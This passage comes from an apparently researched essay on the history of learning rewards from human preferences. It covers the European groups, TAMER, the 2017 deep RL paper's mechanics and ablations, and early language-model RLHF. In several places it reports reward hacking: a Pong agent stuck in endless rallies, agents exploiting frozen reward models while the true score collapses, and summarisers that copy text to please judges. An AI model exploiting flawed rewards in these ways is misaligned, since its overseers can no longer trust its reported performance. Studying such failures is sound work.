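| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | about 15 | a program | clusters of sensor readings |
| Christiano and colleagues, robotics | 700 | mostly contractors | the robot's positions and speeds |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 | contractors | screen images |
| Metcalf and colleagues, walking and running | 50 or 500 | a program | the robot's measurements |
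| Metcalf and colleagues, robot arm | 2,500 or 10,000 | a program | the robot's measurements |
| *CRED*, tabletop task | 6 | people | four named features |
| *Asking Smarter Questions* | 10 | people | named features, one of them underspecified |

The gap has narrowed but not closed. In the table, people teach a robot with ten answers or fewer only where researchers have already named the features that matter, and Wirth and colleagues hoped to avoid that expert work. The deep method that learns from 50 answers does so only on walking and running tasks, with answers from a program that made no mistakes. The two recent studies with people don't test Akrour's case either, because the researchers fixed the correct reward in advance and measured how well the robot recovered it, rather than having participants teach the robot their own preferences.

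Several methods also need fewer answers because they use other data, which somebody has to collect. *UBP2* (2026) lists earlier methods that rely on human demonstrations, a stock of recorded experience, or a reward model trained on similar tasks. Its own method learns from scratch, which the paper describes as a more realistic test of how much feedback a method needs.

Others have returned to the school's interest in choosing questions carefully. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) select informative comparisons in batches, so that several judges can answer at once. This saves waiting time but helps little when only one person's opinion counts. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes an attempt to combine older statistical methods, which need few answers but scale poorly, with reward models that scale well. Wirth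 and colleagues had called for much the same in 2017, when they asked for either kernel methods that could handle larger problems or deep networks that could learn from less data.

For some users, it may be better to stop asking for comparisons. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) concerns robots that assist people with paralysis, for whom answering many questions can be a burden. Covering every pair of options in one situation would take 153 comparisons. Participants instead watched the robot's task in stages and commented in their own words, which took a little over six minutes on average. The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words, and even a short one can give a reason, unlike a choice between two clips.

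## The fourth explanation: research fashions and missing demand

The groups at least partly chose to use simulated judges, small tasks and a tight limit on questions. Even with different choices, they might have found few followers if other researchers were working on other problems or had no use for the method. People tend to call this fashion, a term that covers three separate claims.

The first claim is that attention went to rival topics, initially inverse RL and then deep RL on games with built-in scores. Counts of papers by topic and year would be good evidence for this, as would researchers' accounts of why they chose one topic over another. The second claim is that the European school published in venues that deep-learning researchers seldom read. Supporting it would require examples of people who could have used the work but didn't know about it. The third claim is that nobody yet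 had a product or a safety problem that called for an agent trained on human judgement. If so, the method should have spread soon after somebody did.

Researchers write papers to present methods, not to explain how others received them, so each claim rests mostly on inference from dates, venues and reference lists.

### Where the attention went

On a slide in her 2013 talk, Sebag listed three ways an agent can learn: from a reward function, from an expert's demonstrations, or from a teacher's comparisons. For reward functions she cited two textbooks, and for demonstrations two lines of work that had been running since 2004 and 2005. For comparisons she cited only her own group's papers from 2011 and 2012. She left out the German papers, so the list is incomplete, but it gives a fair idea of the head start that demonstrations had.

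The school also borrowed its formal model, a decision process with the reward removed, from this rival. The model came from a 2004 paper by Abbeel and Ng on learning from demonstrations. In their 2013 survey, Wirth and Fürnkranz point out that a demonstration is itself an implicit preference, since it marks the expert's run as better than all others. Researchers already working on inverse RL could easily have concluded that learning from preferences was a minor variant of it.

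Inverse RL also had better results to show. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) lists a helicopter that flew aerobatics autonomously and a robot that navigated rough terrain, both from 2010. At about that time, the school was balancing pendulums and steering a simulated robot through a maze. A researcher who saw both and chose demonstrations was responding to evidence, so it seems unfair to call that choice "fashion".

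Games pulled attention away for a different reason. An Atari game has a built-in reward that is the same for every laboratory, so researchers who work on one don't have to ask where the reward should come from. That question was the school's whole subject. Christiano and colleagues open their 2017 paper by observing that the recent successes in scaling up RL had come in domains with a "well-specified reward function".

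The timing only partly fits, though. Deep RL can have drawn people away from 2014 onwards, but not in 2011 or 2012.

Deep RL also created a need for human help. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) write that a major problem of deep RL is the amount of data it requires, since an agent may need millions of samples to learn one video game. They add that researchers often use human guidance to speed up learning. So the deep RL work that made preferences look marginal around 2015 later gave people a reason to want them, and it also supplied the algorithms that Christiano's team used.

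### Whether the papers were hard to find

The venues seem to have been a handicap. The French group's first two papers appeared at ECML PKDD, which covers data mining as well as machine learning. Wirth and Fürnkranz presented *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-Based Feedback* (2013) at a London conference on intelligent data analysis. Someone who followed only NIPS and ICML would have missed all three papers.

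But the French group also posted APRIL on the free preprint server arXiv in August 2012. Christiano and colleagues did find the European work. They cite twelve earlier papers on RL from human ratings, rankings or preferences, and the three European groups wrote six of them. They say they follow the basic approach of two papers, one of which is APRIL, published at ECML PKDD.

This shows only that Christiano's team knew the papers by June 2017. Researchers often complete a reference list after the experiments are done, so the team may have designed its method before finding the earlier work. Even then, anyone who searched for the papers could find them despite the venue. The venue more likely affected people who weren't searching, but who might have come across the idea if it had appeared in the proceedings of a conference they already attended.

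There is a faint sign of such an effect. When Zhang and colleagues summarised the older preference methods in 2019, they cited both of the school's papers from large general conferences, *Programming by Feedback* (ICML) and *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, AAAI 2016), but only two of its other nine. However, the ICML and AAAI papers were also the French group's last and Darmstadt's most recent, and a short survey would naturally cite the latest version of a method.

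Other groups' experience suggests that venue was not a major cause. Wilson's and Jain's papers at NIPS reached the audience that the Europeans are said to have missed, but neither led to many similar papers.

### The groups outside Europe

If something about the European groups held the idea back, similar work elsewhere should have done better. The most useful comparison is TAMER, the Texas method for training agents with live numerical feedback. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, reported that lay users could train agents on two tasks without anyone coding a reward function. Their results also indicated that these agents needed less experience than agents that learned alone. The Texas group therefore had lay teachers, which the European groups mostly lacked, two years before the first European papers. It published the work at a conference on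 knowledge capture, which was no better a venue than the European groups had.

The best way to compare the groups' reach would be to count citations to each, year by year up to 2016. A rougher measure is how many works of each kind a later survey cites. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues cite nine works from 2001 to 2016 on learning from a trainer's running feedback, and five from the same period on learning from preferences. Peter Stone co-wrote both the survey and the TAMER paper, so the survey probably covers work related to TAMER more fully than the school's work. Even so, nine papers in sixteen years, three of them by Knox and Stone, is a small field.

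Preference work outside Europe was even more scattered. The nine papers by outsiders in the school's overview came from about seven teams. Apart from Jain's team at Cornell and the work on Othello, each appears only once. Wilson's team in Oregon and Sugiyama's in Japan, for example, each have one paper, from 2012. Most of these researchers seem to have tried the idea once and moved on, or at least to have published nothing more that the surveyors counted.

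In 2011, Pilarski's group in Alberta also worked with live human feedback, but its agent learned only during runs when the trainer gave feedback. This would have limited the method's use anywhere. Christiano and colleagues considered this approach infeasible for Atari because an agent needs so much experience there.

It is also informative to compare when different kinds of human guidance moved to deep networks. Inverse RL goes back to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, and Christiano's team cites 2016 work by Finn and colleagues as an example of scaling it up to deep learning. Warnell and colleagues introduced Deep TAMER, the deep version of TAMER, in 2018.

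| What the person provides | Early paper | Deep version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (inverse RL) | 2000 | 2016 | 16 years |
| Numerical feedback (TAMER) | 2009 | 2018 | 9 years |
| Comparisons | 2011 | 2017 | 6 years |

The starting years are somewhat arbitrary, since earlier work on numerical feedback and on comparisons exists. The finishing years are harder to dispute. Three methods from different groups, which had received very different amounts of attention, moved to deep networks within about two years of each other. We would expect this if a lack of the same tools had held all three back. It is hard to reconcile with a cause peculiar to Darmstadt, Marburg or Orsay, especially as comparisons moved to deep networks sooner after their first papers than the other two methods did.

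TAMER also weakens the explanation that the European work stayed small because it relied on simulated judges. TAMER had real lay users from the beginning, support from an American university and a senior researcher who stayed with the subject, yet it went nine years without a breakthrough. If the Europeans had run proper studies with people in 2012, their field would probably have grown only to about the size of TAMER's.

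### Money and careers

The French preference work had a sponsor with a concrete need, the swarm project Symbrion, which paid for Akrour's work and ran from 2008 to 2013. His doctorate and the French group's run of papers both ended in 2014. The work may have stopped because the funding ended or because Akrour left, and the dates fit both explanations equally well.

The German groups did not depend on Symbrion. The German Research Foundation's programme on autonomous learning helped fund the 2017 survey, so some public money for the subject was still available in Germany when output had dropped to one paper a year. It would help to know how much the programme spent on preferences and whether the groups asked for more. From the dates alone, a loss of funding looks like a possible cause in France and a weaker one in Germany.

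Akrour's career shows how much a small field depends on what a few young researchers do next. At Darmstadt he worked on robotics and entropy regularisation, which keeps an agent's behaviour varied while it learns. He then spent six months in Finland working on RL and computer vision. He got a research post at INRIA's Lille centre in 2022 and now runs his crop-management project, funded by the French national research agency. An engineer joined the project in May 2024 and a doctoral student that October, ten years after *Programming by Feedback*.

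His 2024 lecture lists these moves without giving reasons. Postdoctoral researchers usually work on their host's topics, and having their own position makes it easier to return to an old interest. By 2022 it had also become much easier to raise money for research on preferences. Either reason would explain his return, and both probably contributed.

Akrour's years away from preference learning were still useful to it, since Akrour now proposes entropy-regularised deep RL as one way to make it reliable enough to work with few answers. But in 2015 and 2016, when the tools for a deep version were becoming available, Akrour, the French author who knew the problem best, was working on something else. By the time the survey came out, its four authors belonged to three different groups, one of them at Lincoln in England.

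Even with one or two more people, the school might not have got to deep networks first. Stone's group in Texas kept publishing on human feedback, yet Deep TAMER still came out after the 2017 preference paper.

### Who needed an agent trained on judgement

Before 2017, most of the needs that researchers named were narrow or still in the future. Swarm robotics was a practical problem for Symbrion but for few others. Knox and Stone justified TAMER by predicting that learning agents would move into areas where mistakes cost money, such as autonomous driving and financial investment. That was a reasonable forecast in 2009, but no car company was then looking for a way to let passengers train its cars.

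Most users also had a tolerable alternative, which was to guess a reward, watch the result and adjust. This is tedious, as the school rightly complained. But on a task with two state variables, an engineer can usually find a workable reward in an afternoon, and a weak learning algorithm is unlikely to find and exploit a subtle flaw in it. The school's methods would have spared users some tedium, but people tolerate tedious work for a long time before they change their methods.

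Christiano and colleagues treat the same difficulty as more serious. If a robot is given a simple reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, they write, it will often maximise the reward without doing what anyone wanted. They connect this to "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", citing work by Nick Bostrom from 2014, Stuart Russell from 2016, and a 2016 paper on safety problems by Dario Amodei, Christiano and others. They argue that being able to communicate our real objectives to an agent would be a significant step towards dealing with the problem.

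On this view, flaws in a hand-written reward matter more as agents improve, because a more capable agent is better at finding the gap between what the designer wrote and what she meant. More capable algorithms therefore increase the need for a better way of stating goals.

All three works that Christiano's team cites for this concern appeared in 2014 or later, when most of the school's papers were already out. Few machine-learning researchers had voiced the concern before then, so the school could hardly have appealed to it. The school did pick up the new vocabulary quickly. The survey by Wirth and colleagues cites the same 2016 safety paper for the problem of reward hacking, but uses it to explain why rewards are hard to engineer. The survey's stated aim for the field is still to open RL to more tasks and to non-expert users.

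The experiments by Christiano and colleagues are better evidence of a safety motive than their introduction, which mentions usefulness before misalignment. Authors can write almost anything in an introduction. Christiano and colleagues took games that already had a score, hid the score from the agent, and collected hours of human judgements to train agents that, on games such as Breakout, fell well short of ordinary RL. They say outright that they were not aiming to outperform ordinary RL. This approach makes no sense as a way to get a good Atari player, but it suits someone who expects to need agents for tasks that have no score and wants to check beforehand that people can steer them.

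The European groups had also done without the score when they hid the rewards of pendulums and mountain cars, so this wasn't new. The difference is clearer in the four requirements that Christiano and colleagues set for a solution: it should work where people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it, be usable by non-experts, scale to large problems, and need little feedback. The European groups had pursued all of these except scale. Scale can reasonably wait if the aim is to spare an engineer some tuning, but it matters to someone worried about powerful agents, because a method that works only on a pendulum is no help with them.

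So the safety motive probably mattered, more because it gave researchers a reason to try large tasks than because it made preferences attractive in general. It also came from inside the laboratory rather than from customers. Amodei and Christiano had helped write the 2016 paper that set out the problem, and a year later they helped write one that proposed a solution.

### What the years after 2017 add

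The timing of the field's later growth offers a second test. Interest should have picked up from 2018 if the field had lacked a convincing deep-learning result, or from 2022 if it had lacked a product. In 2022 OpenAI released the language models InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, both trained on people's rankings of answers.

Annual citation counts from 2017 to 2026, for the 2017 paper and for the school's main papers, would help greatly in deciding this. Totals are much less useful. Paper Digest, a service that ranks papers by influence using citations, placed Christiano and colleagues' paper fifteenth among those from NeurIPS 2017 in its March 2026 edition. One online catalogue credited the survey by Wirth and colleagues with 409 citations as of April 2026. Automatic counts like this are often unreliable, and many authors cite a survey without working on its subject. Still, 409 citations is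 nearly fifty a year, for a field that had produced about twenty papers in the seven years before the survey. The idea clearly reached far more people after 2017 than before, but neither figure shows when this happened.

The two Texas surveys are more helpful on timing because both predate ChatGPT. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues named only two papers that had made preference methods work with deep RL, the 2017 paper and a 2018 follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues. Even if a short survey leaves some out, two papers in two years suggests that uptake was slow. By June 2021, Zhang and colleagues described "a great deal of research energy" going into alternatives to rewards and demonstrations. This covered five kinds of human guidance, including preferences, and they said rewards and demonstrations were still the most common ways to specify a task. The deep method PEBBLE and *B-Pref*'s set of simulated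 teachers date from the same year.

This looks like slow growth after 2017 that began before the language models arrived. The rise was probably much steeper after 2022, given how widely companies adopted the method, but that is inferred from the products, not from a count of papers.

Language models probably made a bigger difference than Atari did. Games already have a score, so the human judges in the 2017 experiments were mostly replacing something that existed. Nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is, and a company that sells answers cannot rely on a bad guess for long. The school had described this problem since 2011, using swarm robots and cancer patients as examples, but with chatbots a large number of people were paying for the result.

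Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the new interest in 2021. Many people can judge a behaviour that they could not demonstrate or put into a formula, much as a sports coach can correct an athlete who is better than the coach ever was. Guidance can also make learning faster. Both arguments were available in 2011, and the first is close to the one the French group used to introduce APRIL. By 2021, however, agents could do more with the advice.

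## What the 2017 deep learning paper added

Christiano and colleagues write that their 2017 method follows "the same basic approach" as the French group's papers of 2012 and 2014. Their way of asking for feedback closely follows one that Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli proposed in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). They describe their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep RL and teaching agents much more complex behaviour.

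Authors usually have reasons to overstate the novelty of their work, so this is good evidence that the basic approach was not new. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes both French papers as relying on "hand-coded features", which is a little unfair because APRIL found its features by clustering the robot's sensor readings.

### How the system works

The system trains two neural networks at once. One is the policy. The other is the reward model, which takes what the agent observes and does at a single step and returns a number. Three processes keep the networks up to date:

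1. The agent acts in the game or simulator. The reward model scores every step, and an ordinary deep RL algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score.
2. The program cuts short clips from the agent's runs and sends them to a judge in pairs.
3. The program refits the reward model to the judge's answers, and the agent continues with the new version.

The processes run asynchronously, so none waits for the others. While a contractor compares two clips, the agent keeps training on a reward model that reflects only earlier answers. The French group's robots, by contrast, practised for a few rounds and then waited for the expert's verdict.

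For each answer, the program stores the two clips, σ₁ and σ₂, with two numbers, μ(1) and μ(2). These are 1 and 0 if the judge preferred the first clip, 0 and 1 if she preferred the second, and ½ each for a tie. If she could not compare the clips, the program discards the pair.

The reward model learns by predicting these answers. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of its predicted rewards over the steps of each clip. The Bradley–Terry model, which *B-Pref* later used for its simulated teachers, turns these sums into P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂), the probability that the judge prefers the first clip. Here β is 1, so sums of 2 and 1 give a probability of exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 12 and 11 give the same result. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two ratings gives the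 chance that one player beats the other.

Training changes the network to reduce a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer that the judge chose:

loss = −Σ [ μ(1) log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ(2) log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁) ].

In the example, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the judge preferred the first clip and 1.31 if she preferred the second. A tie adds 0.81, which the model could lower to 0.69 by giving both clips the same sum, so ties are informative too.

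The same formula also handles credit assignment. When the judge prefers a clip, the correction raises the predicted reward of every step in it by the same amount and lowers that of every step in the other clip. One answer therefore isn't enough to tell which step mattered. But steps where the agent scores a point appear mostly in clips that judges prefer, while uneventful steps are in both kinds. Over thousands of answers, the changes to the uneventful steps largely cancel out.

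Christiano and colleagues modified the formula to allow for careless answers by assuming a 10% chance that the judge picks at random. This changes the probability in the example from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or 0.71. The change has a larger effect when the sums are further apart. Suppose the sums are 10 and 0 and a contractor presses the wrong key. Without the allowance, this answer adds 10 to the loss instead of 3, and the network may distort its rewards to fit the mistake.

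The 2017 method assumes some chance of a mistake even when two runs differ greatly. This may be one of the few parts of the method with no precedent in the earlier literature. Wirth and colleagues list the error models that earlier algorithms used, and in all of them the chance of a mistake falls to zero, or towards it, as the difference between two runs grows. Those models describe a judge who has trouble with close comparisons, but not one who makes mistakes because they are tired or distracted.

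The program uses an ensemble of three reward models, each fitted to its own random sample of the answers, in which some answers repeat and others are missing. It puts the three models' rewards on a common scale and averages them to get the agent's reward. To choose its questions, the program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and sends the judge those on which the models' predictions differ most. A pair is a good candidate if the models put the chance that the first clip wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a poor one if all three put it at 0.5, because they then agree that the clips are about equally good.

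The judge answers most often at the beginning. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the answers concern an untrained agent that moves at random. On Atari, the first 500 answers concern such an agent, and the program fits the reward model to them before the agent starts to learn, so that the agent does not learn bad behavior from an untrained model. The rate of questions then falls to about half its initial level after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. The program also keeps only the latest 3,000 answers on Atari, so that new ones carry enough weight.

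Christiano and colleagues also had to remove clues to the goal from the tasks. In the standard walking tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over, so an agent that earns even a small positive reward at every step will learn to stay upright just to keep the run going, whatever the judge wants. They replaced these endings with a penalty in the hidden reward, which the agent had to discover from the judge's answers. On Atari, they blacked out the score. They also removed the penalties for using too much force, since a judge cannot see force in a video.

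### Where the parts came from

In the experiments of Wilson's group, the agent showed the expert short runs of two policies that began in the same state. The expert said which was better, and the agent tried to infer a hidden target policy from the answers. As Wirth and colleagues describe the method, the program starts with a probability distribution over policies and updates it after every answer. Let d₁ be the average distance between a policy's own runs and the run the expert preferred, and d₂ the distance to the run she rejected. If that policy is the target, the probability of her answer is

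Φ((d₂ − d₁) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise in her answers. With σ = 1, d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 2, this gives 0.76. The formula has much the same job as the Bradley–Terry model, but it scores whole policies by their resemblance to what the expert liked. No RL takes place, and the program simply returns the most probable policy.

Wilson's group proposed two ways to choose a question. One is to ask about two policies whose runs are likely to differ a lot. The other is to estimate how much each possible question would change the distribution over policies, and ask the one with the largest expected change. On four benchmark problems, the group found that choosing questions with these methods could be much more efficient than picking them at random.

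Christiano and colleagues kept the short runs and pairwise questions, and replaced the distribution over policies with a reward model and deep RL. Their system therefore closely resembles the algorithm that Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann had presented at AAAI in 2016, which the 2017 paper cites only in a list. Wirth and colleagues' overview classifies algorithms by kind of preference, exploration method, timing of questions, optimisation methods and requirements. By these criteria, the 2016 and 2017 algorithms differ only in their optimisation methods. Both learn a reward for single steps from comparisons of trajectories, explore with a partly random policy, and ask more questions after each round of improvement. However, the overview has no column for the length of the runs, where they start or how large the tasks are.

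Two other papers help show when parts of the method appeared. In 2010, Zucker and colleagues learned a score from comparisons of single states and used a planning program to maximise it. In 2014, Gritsenko and Berenson converted preferences into ranks and fitted decision trees to them, which gave a non-linear utility.

| Part of the system | Earliest precedent found | What changed in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
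| A learned reward that an RL algorithm maximises | from demonstrations: Abbeel and Ng, 2004; from comparisons: the French group, 2013 | deep RL, on a reward that changes during training |
| Pairwise questions | about single states: Zucker, 2010; about whole runs: both European papers of 2011 | hundreds or thousands of questions |
| Short segments | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | a length chosen to suit the judges |
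| Segments with different starting states | none for runs; single states: Zucker, 2010 | clips from any point in a run |
| Non-linear reward | Gritsenko and Berenson, 2014 | a deep network fitted directly to the comparisons |
| Questions during training | the French group, 2011 | no waiting for answers, and a falling rate of questions |
| Choosing questions by uncertainty | Akrour and colleagues and Wilson, 2012 | a cruder measure, disagreement among three models |
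| Judges without training | TAMER, 2009, with numerical feedback | contractors who compare clips |

The list depends on what Wirth and colleagues and the 2017 paper cite, so an earlier paper could push some of these dates back. The list also simplifies some influences. For choosing questions by uncertainty, Christiano and colleagues cite the 2014 work on robot grasps by Daniel, Peters and others, so that method had a precedent in Darmstadt, although not in Fürnkranz's group.

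### Comparing clips that start differently

Most earlier algorithms compared runs that began in the same state, because different starting states can skew the comparison. Suppose one clip of Pong starts with the ball near the agent's paddle, and another starts with the ball already flying past it. A judge will prefer the first clip, but perhaps more because of the starting positions than because of how the agent played.

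Christiano and colleagues claim that their algorithm overcame this difficulty, even with judges who did not understand the algorithm. But Wirth and colleagues, whose survey discusses the 2017 paper repeatedly, write that they know of no algorithm that can handle such comparisons. They list the problem among the important open issues and suggest judging a run by how much it improved on the estimated value of its starting state.

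The sentence may be left over from the version of the survey that they submitted in 2016, or they may have thought that the 2017 paper had avoided the problem more than solved it, which is partly true. The contractors had to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and ignore how the agent had got into its situation. If they do so, their preferences depend only on events within the clips, and a model that adds up rewards step by step does not need clips that start from the same state. In the Pong example, it learns that letting the ball past is bad, which is correct whatever caused the miss. A simulated judge follows the instruction automatically because it only adds up the hidden rewards within each clip.

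This solution only works with a reward for single steps. In a method that compares whole policies, such as the evolutionary search by Busa-Fekete's group, a bad start would still count against the policy. But the Darmstadt group's 2016 algorithm learned such a reward, so the group could probably have given judges the same instruction and compared runs with different starts.

Earlier researchers had less need to compare runs with different starting states, because small simulators can start in any state and two runs can easily share one. The larger tasks forced Christiano and colleagues to give up the common starting state, since an Atari screen filled at random is almost never a position that can occur in the game.

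The paper's results show that the approach works in practice, at least on the tasks where the agents learned well. The paper does not isolate the effect by comparing clips with the same start against clips with different starts. The issue also remains open for judges who cannot easily ignore the circumstances. For example, a farmer comparing two simulated seasons, one that began after heavy rain and one that began in a drought, can hardly judge the irrigation without thinking about the weather.

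### What happened without each part

The experiments in which Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced single parts, using a simulated judge, are the best evidence about which parts mattered.

One of the clearest failures came when all the questions were asked at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of movements. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the agent's behaviour changed after the questions stopped. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so the agent's early clips probably contain many lost points and hardly any won ones. A reward model trained only on these clips can learn that losing a point is bad but has little chance to learn that winning one is good, so the agent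 has little incentive to end a rally by scoring.

In a follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze the reward models from successful runs on nine games and trained new agents on them from scratch. None of the new agents did significantly better than the agents that had trained alongside their reward model, although one would expect learning to be easier with a finished reward model than with a half-finished one. On three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) the new agents did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the model wrongly rated highly. When the questions continued during training, the judge could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common, and the score dropped only temporarily.

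Christiano and colleagues do not explain in detail why the robotics tasks needed many more comparisons of single frames than of clips. (They did not test this on Atari, where the reward model needs four frames in a row.) One reason may be that comparisons of single frames reveal only an order. Suppose that frames A, B and C have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0. A perfect judge will prefer A to B and B to C, but she would do the same if B were worth 0.1. If she also prefers a clip with two frames like B to a clip with one A and one C, B must be worth more than the average of A and C. Wirth and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in comparisons of states, which do not show whether one visit to an excellent state is worth more than several visits to a good one.

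In another variant, the simulated judge reported the exact total reward of each clip instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, even though scores give the model far more information per clip. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varies a lot, which makes the scores hard to predict. On Atari, where they reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

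The European groups' founding argument was that people cannot supply meaningful numbers, and this 2017 result supports it more directly than most of their own experiments did. It suggests that comparisons can be a better training signal than scores even when the scores are exactly right, though only for some tasks and for one way of learning from scores.

Choosing questions by disagreement was the weakest part. On some tasks, it performed worse than picking clips at random. Ibarz and colleagues also found no improvement over random selection, and they dropped the ensemble because it slowed training of the reward model. Wilson and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2012. Both results may be right, because the selection methods were different and a well-chosen question matters more when a program asks a few dozen than when it asks thousands. Three networks may also be too few to measure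 uncertainty reliably.

More surprisingly, agents trained by the unmodified system with 1,400 simulated answers did slightly better in the robotics tasks than agents trained on the real reward. The answers contained only information that was already in the real reward, so the advantage must come from how the learned reward represents it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that their model also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to high reward later, which makes the task easier to learn. This is reward shaping, one of the jobs that Wirth and colleagues hoped designers would no longer have to do if they used preferences.

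### Scale, concessions or a new idea

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes its work as scaling up, and the list of parts mostly supports that description. Nearly every part has a precedent, although many came from outside the three European groups. In the 2018 study, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the policy-training algorithm with a very different one, a descendant of deep Q-learning, and had comparable success, so the method evidently did not depend on one clever combination of techniques.

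This engineering was not easy. Christiano and colleagues had to prevent large networks from memorising a few thousand answers, keep two networks stable while each changed what the other learned from, and find every feature of a task that revealed its goal. They report that early experiments led them to several of their solutions. Simply putting a deep network into APRIL would probably have failed.

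Akrour describes the same changes less favourably. In his 2024 lecture, he credits the 2017 paper with one of the first deep versions of the method and a large study of non-expert users. But he also lists three "main concessions" that made the deep version possible, and expresses doubts about each.

The first concerns where the clips come from. The French algorithms searched for a policy worth showing to the expert. The 2017 system picks clips only from runs the agent produced while maximising its current reward, and Akrour asks whether they are diverse enough. On some games they were not diverse enough. Ibarz and colleagues report that agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye from preferences alone. If the agent never reaches anything interesting, all its clips look alike and the judge's choices give it very little information. Human demonstrations helped on both games.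 But these games are also very hard for agents trained on the score, so better clips alone might not have been enough.

Akrour also doubts that three reward models can capture how uncertain the system is about the judge's wishes. He says they are fitted to the same data and differ only in their random starting weights. That is not quite right, since each model is fitted to its own sample of the answers, but three is still a small number. Finally, he considers selecting questions by disagreement too exploratory, and the experiments support this criticism.

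"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" calls its selection method a "crude approximation" and says that questions would ideally be chosen by the expected value of the information, citing APRIL. The difficulty was computing time, because a program has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem before each question to find the best policy to show next. An Atari agent took about a day to train, so training one from scratch for each of 5,500 questions would have taken about 15 years. Akrour mentions ways to reduce this time, such as reusing the previous policy, but also says that solving a reinforcement learning problem between questions remains challenging with deep networks.

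It is harder to say how many extra answers the concessions required. Wirth and colleagues conclude that deep networks solve the scaling problem "to some degree" but need many preferences, and that reducing the number will require better ways of choosing questions. Akrour says the number is orders of magnitude higher than for older methods. But the older methods needed 5 to 40 answers on toy tasks, and nobody had shown that they could teach a simulated robot to walk with any number. On the pendulum, the only task in the 2017 paper that resembles the older ones, Christiano and colleagues used at least 350 answers. They did not try fewer, so the minimum may be much lower. The concessions probably account for part of the difference, and the harder tasks and more flexible reward model for the rest.

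The 2017 paper arguably also made a conceptual advance, or perhaps two. One candidate is asking people about short clips, which they can judge quickly. Wilson's group had already used short runs, and in 2012 Akrour and colleagues had written that an expert may like only a fragment of a run. But Wilson's judge was a program, which could judge a long run as easily as a short one. Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length to suit people, which reduced the time the judge spent rather than the number of answers she had to give. This was useful, but a fairly small step from what others had done.

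The stronger candidate for a new contribution is the discovery that an agent will exploit a reward model unless the judge keeps correcting it. The French group had alternated between training and questions since 2011, but for a different reason. Wirth and colleagues explain the practice as a matter of efficiency, because a program that optimises an early, inaccurate utility for too long wastes time on poor runs. The Pong experiment in the 2017 paper showed that an agent can become very good at the wrong task and stay stuck on it.

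The older methods gave researchers less opportunity to discover this. The French group's linear utility assigned a weight of zero to any sensor state the expert had never seen, so only a deliberate exploration bonus gave the robot an incentive to seek out such states. A deep network assigns a number to every possible situation, including those unlike anything in its training data, and a strong RL algorithm will look for the situations where that number is too high. The finding was new, but it came from the scaling. With a pendulum and 37 adjustable weights, the agent would have had far fewer ways to go wrong.

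## What the language-model papers added, and which older ideas returned

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI applied the 2017 method to text. A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In RL terms, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each new token is an action. The researchers asked people to choose the best of several texts and trained a reward model on the choices. They then used RL to train the language model to generate texts that the reward model scored highly. Three papers by overlapping teams developed this procedure, beginning with short passages of fiction and ending with InstructGPT.

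Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way. After it was trained on 5,000 human choices, people preferred its continuations to those of the model without this training 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The team also trained a version using a program that classified product reviews as positive or negative in place of human judges. People preferred the version trained on human choices in 77% of cases, so the program was a poor substitute for human judges even on a task as simple as writing cheerfully.

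Summaries went less well. Trained on 60,000 human choices, the models mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The hired judges preferred these copies to summaries written by people, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues saw this as a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the judges had assessed.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained their judges more carefully and used larger models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They worked with Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the writers' summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, was preferred 43% of the time.

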